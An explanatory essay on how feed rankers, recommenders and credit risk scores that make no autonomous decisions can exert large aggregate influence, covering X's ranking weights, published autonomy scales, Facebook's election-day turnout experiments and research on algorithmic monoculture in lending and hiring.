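# Large aggregate influence from AI systems that make no autonomous decisions

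## What ranking, recommendation and classification systems do

Ranking systems, recommenders and risk scores order, suggest or label things for people, who then decide what to do. A ranking system sorts items (posts, search results, job applicants) by a predicted score. A recommender also picks which items to show. A risk score estimates how likely a person or case is to belong to some class, such as borrowers who will default. Most of these systems now use machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to records of past behaviour and use it to make predictions about new cases.

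Such a system has little autonomy in any single choice, because a person does the clicking, buying or signing. But one system can take part in billions of choices, and a small effect on each may add up to a large change across a population. Autonomy levels grade how far a system acts without a human choosing or approving each step, so they reflect its small role in each choice but not the number of choices it affects.

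Social media feeds are the most familiar example, but there are many others. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 articles on recommenders in social media, online retail, urban mapping and generative AI. It covers Netflix suggesting a film, Google Maps proposing a route and a chatbot answering a prompt. The chatbot is a slightly awkward fit because it composes something new, while a feed arranges what other people have already made.

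### How a feed puts posts in order

The fullest public account of a working feed comes from X, formerly Twitter. X (2026) published code for its default feed, "For You", with notes on each stage.

When someone opens the app, the software fetches the posts they recently liked, answered or shared, and the list of accounts they follow. Then it gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from followed accounts, which are kept in memory. Others come from a search of everyone else's posts. For this search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and a second network turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. A high total means that the post resembles what the user has responded to before.

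Filters then throw out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from an account the user has blocked or muted.

The remaining posts go to the main model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) that X adapted from Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. For each post, the model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions. Some are welcome, such as liking, replying, sharing, clicking and spending time on the post, and these are collectively called engagement. Others are unwelcome, such as blocking the author or reporting the post. The model's input includes only the user's history and the post being scored, so the score does not depend on the other candidates.

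Fifteen probabilities do not yet make an order. To get one, the software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

X gives positive weights to actions it counts as good signs and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports, so a post that seems likely to provoke those ranks lower. The software then lowers scores for authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts scores for posts from accounts the user does not follow. It sorts the posts by final score, takes the top of the list, runs a last check for spam, gore and deleted posts, and displays the results.

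The system then records the user's response and uses it as part of the history behind the next request. The response also becomes training data, so over time the model learns partly from behaviour that its own rankings helped produce. How often platforms retrain their models is mostly a trade secret, and Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI coevolution* that researchers have no information on it.

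### What the weights do

The choice of weights can change which post ranks first. Suppose that a feed predicts only likes and replies, and that two posts compete for the top place. Post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. Post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply. The weight of a like stays at 1, and only the weight of a reply changes.

| Weight of a reply | Score of post A | Score of post B | Which goes first |
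|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.34 | B |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.19 | B |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | tie |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | A |

Halving the reply weight from 10 to 5 narrows the gap between the posts but doesn't change their order. The order flips only when the weight falls below 3, because B's advantage in replies (0.02 times the weight) is then smaller than its deficit in likes (0.06). The posts, the user and the accuracy of the predictions are the same in every row. Doubling every weight wouldn't change the order, since it depends only on the ratios between the weights.

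A ratio of ten likes to one reply is realistic. X released its actual weights in August 2026. Its head of product expected the release to leave people "fairly shocked", according to a TechCrunch interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The trade publication Social Media Today reported that a like was worth half a point, a reply about 5 points and copying a post's link 20 points, so a reply counted about as much as ten likes and a copied link as much as forty.

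The weights in a feed-ranking system depend on what the company wants from the feed, such as time on the app, advertising revenue or contented users. A model can learn from data how likely a reply is, but the data cannot settle how much a reply should be worth compared with a like. Even a company that tunes its weights by automated experiment has to choose what the experiment should maximise. X states that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from its system, but this describes how the system makes predictions, not how much each predicted action is worth.

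Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release of X's ranking code, tracked the weight for a predicted tap on "not interested". His *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* puts it at −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, and says it had reached −55.72 by about the start of December. The first two changes are exactly 10 per cent each, which looks more like a number adjusted by hand than one fitted to data. This is one person's reading, and Mick notes that the public code is missing at least one switch near the end of the ranking.

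Older material also shows platforms assigning weights to engagement and changing those weights. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises leaked Facebook documents that set out a points system, which gave one point for each like and which Facebook adjusted constantly. Social Media Today reported that an earlier version of X's formula gave +75 to a reply that the post's author then engaged with. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that the file of weights changed once soon after Twitter first released its code in 2023.

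The clearest example of people controlling a ranking system is a dispute in August 2026 over X's "For You" feed. Researchers had compared the feeds of 715 American users with those users' stated values and found that the feed favoured posts that clashed with them. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), attributes this to platforms using engagement as a stand-in for interest because it is easy to measure, and to people engaging readily with what annoys them. Replies in particular were suspected of contributing to the mismatch. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, they made up under seven per cent of interactions but counted for much more than likes.

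Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, did not dispute the mechanism, but answered that staff had known angry replies were bringing people more ragebait and had therefore multiplied the reply prediction by fifteen whenever the post came from a friend. In the example above, if A were a friend's post, its reply term would rise from 0.10 to 1.50 and its total to 1.60, far above B's 0.34. Bier said the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but the writer at Engadget saw no such improvement in their own feed. Whichever of them is right, a few people changed one multiplier and the software applied it to every user, without any employee having to look at individual feeds. In the same way, X moved replies from friends further up in comment sections that July, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*.

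### Risk scores and thresholds

The person who receives a risk score usually has to choose between two actions, such as lending or refusing, releasing or detaining, or investigating a case or leaving it alone. The score therefore needs a threshold above which a case gets the label "high risk".

A lender's model might give an applicant a 0.12 chance of default. If the model is well calibrated, about 12 in every 100 people with that score will default. Whether 0.12 is high depends on how much the lender loses by lending to someone who defaults and by rejecting someone who would have repaid. If a repaid loan earns the lender 1,000 and a default loses 9,000, the expected profit on an applicant with default probability p is 1,000 × (1 − p) − 9,000 × p, which is positive only when p is below 0.10. With the threshold there, the applicant is high risk. If the lender finds a way to recover more from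 defaulters, so that a default loses only 4,000, the break-even point rises to 0.20 and the same applicant becomes low risk with an unchanged score.

The threshold has the same role as the weights in a feed. The model estimates the probability, people decide how much each kind of error matters, and the software applies their decision to everyone. If 8,000 of the lender's 100,000 applicants have scores between 0.10 and 0.20, moving the cut-off from one of these values to the other relabels all 8,000. The label is also a weak claim about any one applicant, because with a threshold of 0.10, most of the people just above it would have repaid.

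Sometimes capacity sets the cut-off, and nobody weighs the harms of setting it higher or lower. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing in which a model ranks a city's districts by expected crime and officers go each day to those at the top. The number of available officers determines how far down the ranking they go.

Feeds also contain classifiers of this kind. X uses them to detect spam, sort posts by subject and enforce its rules, and the ranking can use their labels directly. Mick found a recently added label for posts that fish for replies. The label stops predicted replies from counting towards a post's score, though the missing switch leaves it uncertain whether this is live. If post B in the example had that label, its score would fall from 0.34 to 0.04, putting it well below A.

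### Three senses of "no autonomous decision"

People who say that such a system makes no autonomous decisions may mean any of three different things.

People who say that recommenders make no autonomous decisions may mean that the user chooses from the list the system provides. This is the usual defence of recommenders, and it fits researchers' definition of them as algorithms that suggest. Nobody has to read the first post, buy the first product or take the first route. But on X, the search, filtering and sorting all run before the list appears, so the user neither accepts nor turns down a post that ranked too low to be shown.

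When people say that a system makes no autonomous decisions, they may mean that an official signs off. A loan officer, judge or caseworker reads the risk score and can depart from it. The official makes the choice, but someone else, such as the borrower, bears the result. How well this arrangement protects that person depends on whether the official has the time, information and standing to disagree with the score.

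Or they may mean that the output is too minor to count as a decision. Few people would call putting post B above post A for one user on one afternoon a decision in the sense that refusing a loan is one. Yet the software chooses that placement without a human picking or approving it, and does the same for the next user a moment later. If a decision were any selection among alternatives that no person reviews, a feed ranker would be among the most autonomous systems in use. The low stakes of each placement keep it out of that class, but they have no bearing on who or what made the selection.

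A single product can fit more than one of these descriptions. On a feed, the user picks what to read, and the software sets the order unsupervised. The grade will depend largely on which of the two the grader looks at.

### How many people these systems reach

Reach is the number of people or decisions that a system affects in a given period. Meta (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that an average of 3.60 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in June 2026, up 3 per cent from a year earlier. That is more than 40 per cent of the world's population.

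Meta's total of 3.60 billion daily users overstates the audience for its ranked feeds. As The Independent noted in September 2025, when the total was 3.54 billion, it covers Messenger and WhatsApp as well as Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Someone who only messages relatives may rarely encounter a ranking system. Even so, if only a tenth of those 3.60 billion users scrolled past fifty ranked posts a day, Meta's software would place 18 billion posts daily.

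People were giving advice on what to read, buy or listen to long before software existed. Pedreschi and colleagues mention the librarian who picks out a book and the friend who recommends an album, and argue that recommender systems differ in being pervasive, persuasive, fast and complex, and in recording every suggestion and response. Errors also spread differently. Librarians have their own tastes, so one librarian's blind spot is unlikely to be shared by all the others. When a platform misjudges the worth of a reply, the error affects every feed that uses the formula on the same day.

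## How autonomy scales grade a system one decision at a time

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a person could operate an underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms from a distance, with a computer doing part of the job. Its ten levels describe how the operator and the computer might divide a decision, and later scales for grading how much a machine decides for itself borrow heavily from them.

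At level 1 the operator does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it in time. From level 7 to level 10 the computer acts by itself and tells the operator less and less about what it did.

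A feed ranker like X's belongs at level 3 if the decision is what to read next, because it cuts a large pool of posts to a short list and the reader picks from it. A credit score that a loan officer reads before deciding belongs at level 4 once the lender's threshold has turned it into a label, since "high risk" amounts to a suggestion to refuse the loan. A bare probability is harder to place because it doesn't amount to a suggestion until somebody sets a cut-off.

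Sheridan later revised the approach with Parasuraman and Wickens. Their paper from 2000, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offers a way to decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. It separates four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Both test systems rate high on the first two and low on the others. These four ratings describe the systems better than a single number does, but they still cover only one operator and one machine.

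### From cars to chatbots

The best-known autonomy scale is J3016, from the engineering association SAE, which grades driving automation from 0 to 5. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), its levels differ in how restricted the driving conditions are, which driving tasks the software handles, and who takes over when something goes wrong. At level 2, the car combines several automated functions, but the driver has to stay engaged. A level 4 car can operate without a driver only under certain conditions.

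Neither test system drives a vehicle, so driving levels apply here only by analogy. A feed that helps someone find things to read is something like driver assistance, which is level 1. A credit score that only informs a loan officer's decision is closer to a warning light, and a car with only warning lights is level 0.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) proposes a six-level autonomy scale for AI in general: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. It places looking things up with a search engine at level 1 (tool), where the person controls the task and hands over the dull parts. It places getting most of one's entertainment from "a sophisticated recommender system" at level 2 (consultant), where the AI has a substantive role but only when a person invokes it, though just opening the app starts the ranking. By the same criteria,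 the credit score also fits level 2, since the officer asks for it and it does a substantive part of the assessment.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) name five levels of autonomy after the user's role: operator at level 1, then collaborator, consultant, approver and, at level 5, an observer whose only control is an emergency off-switch. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without user involvement, so it is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent that has to check with its user before every step has low autonomy.

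On this scale the feed ranker and the credit score are both at level 1, because the reader and the loan officer stay in charge and the software only makes suggestions. But Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. For a credit score that is the loan officer, so the applicant, who has the most to lose, has no role on the scale.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, thought that autonomy alone was too little to go on. They graded agents on four properties, each from 0 to 5:

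- autonomy, or how far the agent acts without outside direction
- efficacy, or how much it can change its surroundings
- goal complexity, or how hard its goals are to plan for and balance
- generality, or how many kinds of task it can do

The feed ranker gets 1 for autonomy, as it performs a single automated task. Its efficacy is 2, the grade for a system with limited powers that affects the outside world only through people. Its goal complexity is 1, or perhaps 2 if weighing fifteen predictions against each other counts as a harder goal. Its generality is 1. The credit score gets much the same grades, though its goal complexity may be 0, because estimating a probability is hardly pursuing a goal. (An entity with no goal is not an agent in their account.)

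For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, at 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. So even when the profile includes three properties besides autonomy, software that arranges the news for a large part of a country looks about as consequential as software that plays a board game.

A scale made only for recommenders puts ordinary feeds lower still. *Autonomous Information Seeking*, a July 2026 survey by Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, grades recommenders from level 0 to level 6 by how much they plan, how much context they remember, how flexibly they interact with people, and how readily they adapt. "Passive" rankers, which score a catalogue in one step when someone asks, are at level 0. A single agent that plans, uses tools and checks its own work is at level 4, a team of agents is at level 5,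 and a hypothetical society of agents is at level 6. Over 40 per cent of the papers in the survey concern level 4.

On that scale, an experimental holiday planner with fifty testers could rank four levels above a feed with a billion readers. The two might produce the same kind of output, since Lin and colleagues note that many of the newer systems still end by showing a ranked list.

### The choice of task decides the grade

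All these scales apply to one system doing one kind of task, and most of the grades depend on how a person and a machine share that task. The grader therefore has to define the task first. A feed can be graded near the bottom of a scale if the task is choosing what to read, but at the top if the task is putting the posts in order.

Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent's autonomy by first running it without help from a user, then gradually adding help until it succeeds. An agent that succeeds without help is at level 5. A feed ranker whose task is to sort posts by predicted engagement would therefore be at level 5, and so would a credit model whose task is to estimate a probability of default. Feng and colleagues recognize that simple software can be highly autonomous. They give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator but does sums in the background all day without supervision.

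The jump is smaller on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. They rated AlphaGo only 3, although it chooses every move itself, because people still start and end the games and handle technical problems. A feed ranker depends on people in a similar way, since users open the app and engineers maintain the weights.

A system's autonomy grade can change when the grader starts from the person harmed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) classifies 1,901 AI incidents, partly by the OECD's four levels of autonomy. Under its coding rules, "the person harmed is never the human in the loop". If a feed shows someone a harmful post that nobody reviewed, the system counts as "human-out-of-the-loop", the most autonomous class, even though that person chose to open the app and read the post. A credit score counts as "in the loop" if a loan officer considers each case, but out of the loop if the lender applies its threshold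 automatically.

The table below includes Morris and colleagues' grade for the recommender and Lin and colleagues' grade for the passive ranker. The other grades come from applying the published definitions to the two test systems.

| Scale | Feed ranker, if the task is choosing what to read | Feed ranker, if the task is ordering posts | Credit score read by an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1–10 | 3 | 9 or 10 | 4 |
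| SAE J3016 (by analogy), 0–5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Morris and colleagues, 0–5 | 2 | no clear place | 2 |
| Feng and colleagues, 1–5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy only, 0–5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Lin and colleagues, 0–6 | 0 | 0 | not applicable |
| OECD levels in *Whose Risks Count?* | human support | out of the loop | in the loop |

Lin and colleagues grade a system on planning, memory and conversation, so the grade stays at 0 whether or not a person reviews the result. Ordering posts has no clear place on Morris and colleagues' scale, because they expect a fully autonomous system to know when to consult people, and a feed ranker never consults them.

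Whichever task is graded, a ranker with a thousand readers gets the same number as one with a billion. Feng and colleagues' proposed "autonomy certificates" also leave out audience size. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's technical specifications or its operating environment. Growing from a thousand users to a billion would not trigger a renewal, unless someone counted the users as part of the environment.

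The grades also leave out whether a system's errors are correlated. Suppose a credit model misjudges 5,000 of 100,000 applicants. The errors might be spread fairly evenly across groups, or nearly all of them might fall on freelancers because the model misreads irregular earnings. The loan officer has the same role in both cases, so the autonomy grade is the same, but in the second case freelancers as a group have trouble borrowing.

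### Scales that come close to counting people

Morris and colleagues list example risks for each level, and some of these concern whole populations. At level 2, which includes the recommender, the risks are over-trust, radicalisation and targeted manipulation. Level 3 includes "rapid societal change", and level 4 includes mass loss of jobs. They don't treat a low level as harmless, but the risks follow from the level and don't determine it, so a recommender that radicalised a million people would stay at level 2.

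"Levels of AGI" does say that risk depends on context, meaning the interface, the task, the scenario and the end-user, but it doesn't include the number of end-users. Its separate levels of general intelligence exclude that number on principle, because it defines them by what a system could do rather than how widely it has been deployed.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy grade looks more promising, since it is supposed to measure impact. It combines how much a system can change its surroundings with what kind of surroundings they are. A "mediated" environment is one where people have to interpret the output, decide or act before anything happens in the physical world. The last two columns of their matrix show how much the surroundings matter:

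| Degree of impact | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 4 | 5 |

Having people between the system and its effects lowers the grade by one at every degree of impact. This is reasonable if those people catch mistakes, but less convincing if each of them passes on a small nudge without noticing it.

The degree of impact is also open to argument. Constrained or minor impact is typically "localized, temporary, and limited in scope", which fits the effect of one evening on a feed. Intermediate impact means noticeable and lasting change across several parts of a system, which might fit the same feed's effect on a whole country's news, if that effect is real. A grader could therefore count population effects by judging the feed as a whole. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel didn't do this in their own examples. They gave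 ChatGPT-3.5 an efficacy of 2 because it can influence people's thinking but cannot act without them, and they didn't factor in how many people used it.

The paper does recognise the problem elsewhere. It says that building agents into services with hundreds of millions of users leads to "dramatic spikes in efficacy", and a footnote suggests scale of impact as a possible addition to the matrix, though the published matrix does not include it.

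Cihon and colleagues, who grade agents by inspecting their code, define "impact" even more narrowly. They score the actions the code allows and the environment it can reach. Software that only converses gets the lowest score for actions, and software that can run any program gets the highest. Their method is inexpensive and avoids the risk of running the agent, but they acknowledge that it cannot detect feedback loops, where a system's actions change its environment over time.

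*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, July 2026) is a scheme for companies that build their own agents. It adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises. Any agent at level 5 goes into the high-risk tier, where the recommended controls include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators. But ARC also has twelve other scores, each from 1 to 3, and a single 3 puts a system in that tier.

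One of the twelve is "blast radius", the scale of potential harm. It is 1 for a single user or a small group, 2 for a team or department and 3 for anything enterprise-wide or public-facing. Under ARC, a public feed would land in the top tier even at autonomy level 1. Blast radius is the closest any of these schemes comes to grading reach, but it stops at 3, so a shop's help page with two thousand visitors gets the same score as a feed with two billion readers.

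Liu and colleagues' worked examples include a decision support system, the category that best fits a credit score. They put it at autonomy level 1 or 2, and its twelve scores average 1.42, below the 1.5 that normally separates low from medium risk. It is still in the top tier because it may handle regulated data, which gives it a 3 for data sensitivity. Their purchasing and payments agent, at autonomy level 3, is one tier lower. So a less autonomous system can get more scrutiny under this scheme, but the reason is the confidentiality of its data, and the number of applicants has little effect. Credit decisions appear on a separate checklist, which affects the recommended controls but not the tier.

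ARC also scores "aggregation risk". The top grade, "cross-session or inferential", suggests that this score mainly covers piecing together information from separate sessions, although its description, "harm through accumulation", sounds like it covers small effects adding up. None of the twelve scores measures whether a system repeats the same mistake across many people.

### What the scales are for

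Grading one decision at a time suits the purposes these scales were built for. Sheridan and Verplank wanted to help an operator control a machine at the bottom of the sea. A driver needs to know whether it is safe to look away from the road, and the answer doesn't depend on how many other cars have the same software. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, state that autonomy levels describe how people and an agent share control, review and responsibility. They use a second scale for what the system can perceive and change, and whether anyone can undo its actions.

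Companies use the levels in much the same way. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an enterprise scheme with one grade for what an agent can do and another for how much autonomy the company allows it. The capability grade helps the company decide how much autonomy to allow but does not determine it. A manager deciding where to put an approval step needs that kind of grade, and factoring in the number of users would make it less useful. A small trading program that nobody watches and a closely supervised tool with millions of users might then get the same grade, though the first needs a supervisor and the other needs someone to measure its overall effect.

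Autonomy is also a reasonable concern in itself, because a person who reviews each step can catch errors before they spread. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) make a strong case for caution as autonomy rises, but they find that only some risks grow with it. Other risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level of autonomy. For some values, more autonomy brings benefits as well as risks.

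A simple calculation shows why reach can drop out of the choice of level. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats autonomy as something that an organisation chooses for each class of task, at the point where expected harm and the cost of review balance. Suppose that, at autonomy level a, each case carries an expected harm h(a) and costs c(a) to review. For N cases the total is

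N × (h(a) + c(a))

N multiplies everything in this total, so the value of a that minimizes it is the same for ten cases as for ten billion. If harms are separate and add up, someone choosing an approval step can ignore the size of the audience. Size still matters when deciding which systems to worry about first, because the total grows with N.

The calculation also assumes that the harm per case stays the same as the number of cases grows. This assumption fails if a shared mistake shuts a group out of a whole market, or if small changes in what each person reads alter an election. Then h depends on N as well as on a, and the best level of autonomy for a small system may be wrong for a large one. Reviewing cases one at a time may not help much, because each case can look fine by itself.

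The scales are hardest to defend when people use a low grade to justify light oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents at autonomy level 1 may need only simple measures such as periodic review, because their actions are predictable and tightly constrained. They also think highly specialised agents are unlikely to cause systemic effects across several sectors. A feed ranker is highly specialised, but the posts it ranks include news, advertising, politics and health advice.

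Safin and Balta describe a system that scans new legislation, writes briefings and posts them to an internal dashboard. They consider it safe to run with little supervision, even under strict rules. Since it cannot alter any official record, they see little risk of a wrong action with serious consequences. A feed ranker is similar in most respects, since it also reads stored data and arranges a display. But a supervisor reads the briefings on the dashboard and watches for exceptions, while no reader of a personalised feed sees what the software is showing everyone else.

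## How small effects add up, and how the total is measured

To a first approximation, a system's aggregate influence is the number of people it reaches times the average change per person. If a ranking system makes 50 million voters 0.2 percentage points likelier to choose one side, it moves

50,000,000 × 0.002 = 100,000 votes

If those 100,000 voters would otherwise have backed the other side, the margin shifts by 200,000, because one side gains each vote and the other loses it. If they would have stayed at home, it shifts by 100,000.

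The 100,000 is an expected number. Each voter's chance of voting a given way changes by 1 in 500, and nobody could later pick out the people who voted differently because of the ranking. Only a very large experiment can detect the average change. When voters are about evenly split, researchers need roughly a million people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 percentage points.

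### Facebook's election-day experiments

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that Facebook ran on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. It included every adult in the United States who opened Facebook that day. About 60 million saw a message above their feed that urged them to vote. The message had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the people who had pressed it, and pictures of up to six friends who had. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

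People can press a button without voting, so the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher (standard error 0.17) among people who saw the message with friends' faces than among those who saw no message. The message without faces made no measurable difference.

Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends of the people who saw it. The total of 340,000 was about 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population. To show how few votes can decide an election, they note that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the 2000 presidential election, by 537 votes.

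The direct estimate looks too low, since 0.39 per cent of 60 million is 234,000. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) explains why. It reports a 2012 repeat of the experiment, which scaled up the result by the same method. The researchers counted only users they could match to a voting record, then divided by 0.40 because their records came from states with about 40 per cent of registered voters. For 2010 that gives 0.0039 × 6.3 million ÷ 0.40, or about 61,000. This method treats everyone with a nickname or a misspelt name as unaffected, so the true direct effect may have been several times larger. The 280,000 estimate is less certain because it depends on an effect of 0.224 points per close friend, and chance alone produced values up to about 0.18 in the researchers' simulations.

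The 2012 experiment took place during a presidential election, when campaigns were already pressing people hard to vote. Turnout was 74.08 per cent among users assigned to the full treatment and 73.91 per cent among those assigned to no treatment, a gap that could be due to chance. After adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, Jones and colleagues put the effect at 0.24 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated that the treatment produced 90,000 extra votes directly and 180,000 through friends. Multiplying a small effect across many people also multiplies its uncertainty, so the confidence interval corresponds to a range of about 11,000 to 160,000 direct votes.

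These experiments are better evidence for the arithmetic than for claims about ranking. Facebook's staff wrote the message and placed it above the feed for almost everyone, so no ranking system chose who saw it. In 2012 the researchers also tested stories about friends voting, which appeared among the other posts in the feed. They estimated an effect of 0.10 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.26, and found no sign that it spread to friends.

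### One shared model or many separate judges

Many small effects add up to a large total only if their average is not close to zero. When many people decide separately, their biases partly cancel. Suppose 1,000 loan officers each have a bias for or against a certain kind of applicant, drawn independently from a distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The group's average bias is then typically about 2 ÷ √1,000, or 0.06 points. If all 1,000 officers instead follow one model whose bias is drawn from the same distribution, nothing cancels and the average is typically 2 points, about thirty times as large.

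Real loan officers are not independent, because they read the same news and have had similar training. If the correlation between any two officers' leanings is ρ, the standard deviation of the average for n officers is

2 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

With 1,000 officers and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to 0.64 points, ten times the figure for independent officers. A prejudice that all the officers share does not cancel at all. So a shared model is not always worse than the people it replaces. It may be less biased than they are, and one correction to it applies everywhere it is used.

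Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without bias against any group. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff or a vendor's algorithm. One firm's staff make errors independently of the other's. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

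Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how errors arise, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the staff at two firms, yet leads to worse hires in total if both firms use it than if both rely on their staff. Each firm still does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does.

The trap comes from the second hire. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own staff instead, it gets a fresh opinion and may hire a good candidate whom the first ranking placed too low. A firm that switches to the algorithm also takes the best candidate more often, which leaves its rival with a weaker pool.

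To see the size of the loss, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. This is the Mallows model, one of the error models that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider. The factor is 0.5 for staff and 0.46 for the algorithm, so the algorithm is slightly more accurate.

| Ranking used by both firms | Chance that the first hire is the best candidate | Expected total value of the two hires |
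|---|---|---|
| Their own staff | 57% | 2.483 |
| The shared algorithm | 60% | 2.472 |

A firm that went back to using its staff while its rival kept the algorithm would expect a hire worth 1.229 instead of 1.236, so neither firm has a reason to switch back alone. But the total loss is under half a per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on such losses in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare in that market, though it leaves the question open for other models.

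### The same people rejected everywhere

The average quality of decisions can stay the same while some people do much worse. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the share of people who fail with every decision-maker by the share that independent decisions would produce. If three lenders each reject 20 per cent of applicants independently, all three will reject the same 0.8 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the lenders share one model, all three will reject the same 20 per cent, so the ratio is 25.

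Few decision-makers use exactly the same model, but many build theirs from the same parts. When Bommasani and colleagues trained models on three datasets from fairness research, sharing training data reliably increased shared failures. Sharing a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks) had mixed results. Training only a simple layer on top of the foundation model produced more shared failures than adjusting the whole model.

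*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play online games and fits models to the results. On average, the models advised against 41.8 per cent of applications, and recruiters were unlikely to look at those.

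Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none. If the four decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate, about 3 per cent would be rejected from all four. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendation. The researchers' own baseline used the rejection rate for each position, and the observed rate of total rejection was above that baseline for every number of applications. For comparison, they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. In that data, total rejection was about as common as it would be if the decisions were independent.

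This contrast probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor. The earlier researchers deliberately made their invented applicants about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on who was weak. Real applicants differ more, and recruiters working separately would agree about some of them, so some of the excess in the pymetrics data could be justified agreement. Another part has less to do with merit, because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and one bad session can count against someone for most of a year.

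Applying more widely helps, though less than it would if the decisions were independent. At the researchers' request, pymetrics scored a sample of 939 past applicants with 495 of its models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But when the researchers simulated people applying to a plausible range of jobs, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

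Language models have similar problems, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to agree even when they are wrong. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten openly available models, each from a different developer, on simulated hiring in 76 occupations. Each model chose between two invented candidates, and the researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age.

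The researchers tested every model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. The share of candidates excluded by all ten models rose from 5.6 per cent before post-training to 17.3 per cent after. Post-training also made the models better at matching candidates' skills and experience to the job, so much of the new agreement may reflect better judgement. But it made them 3.6 per cent less likely to call back older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten. The share excluded by all ten models ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups. The models were fairly small and the candidates were invented, so these figures are not estimates of what happens to real applicants.

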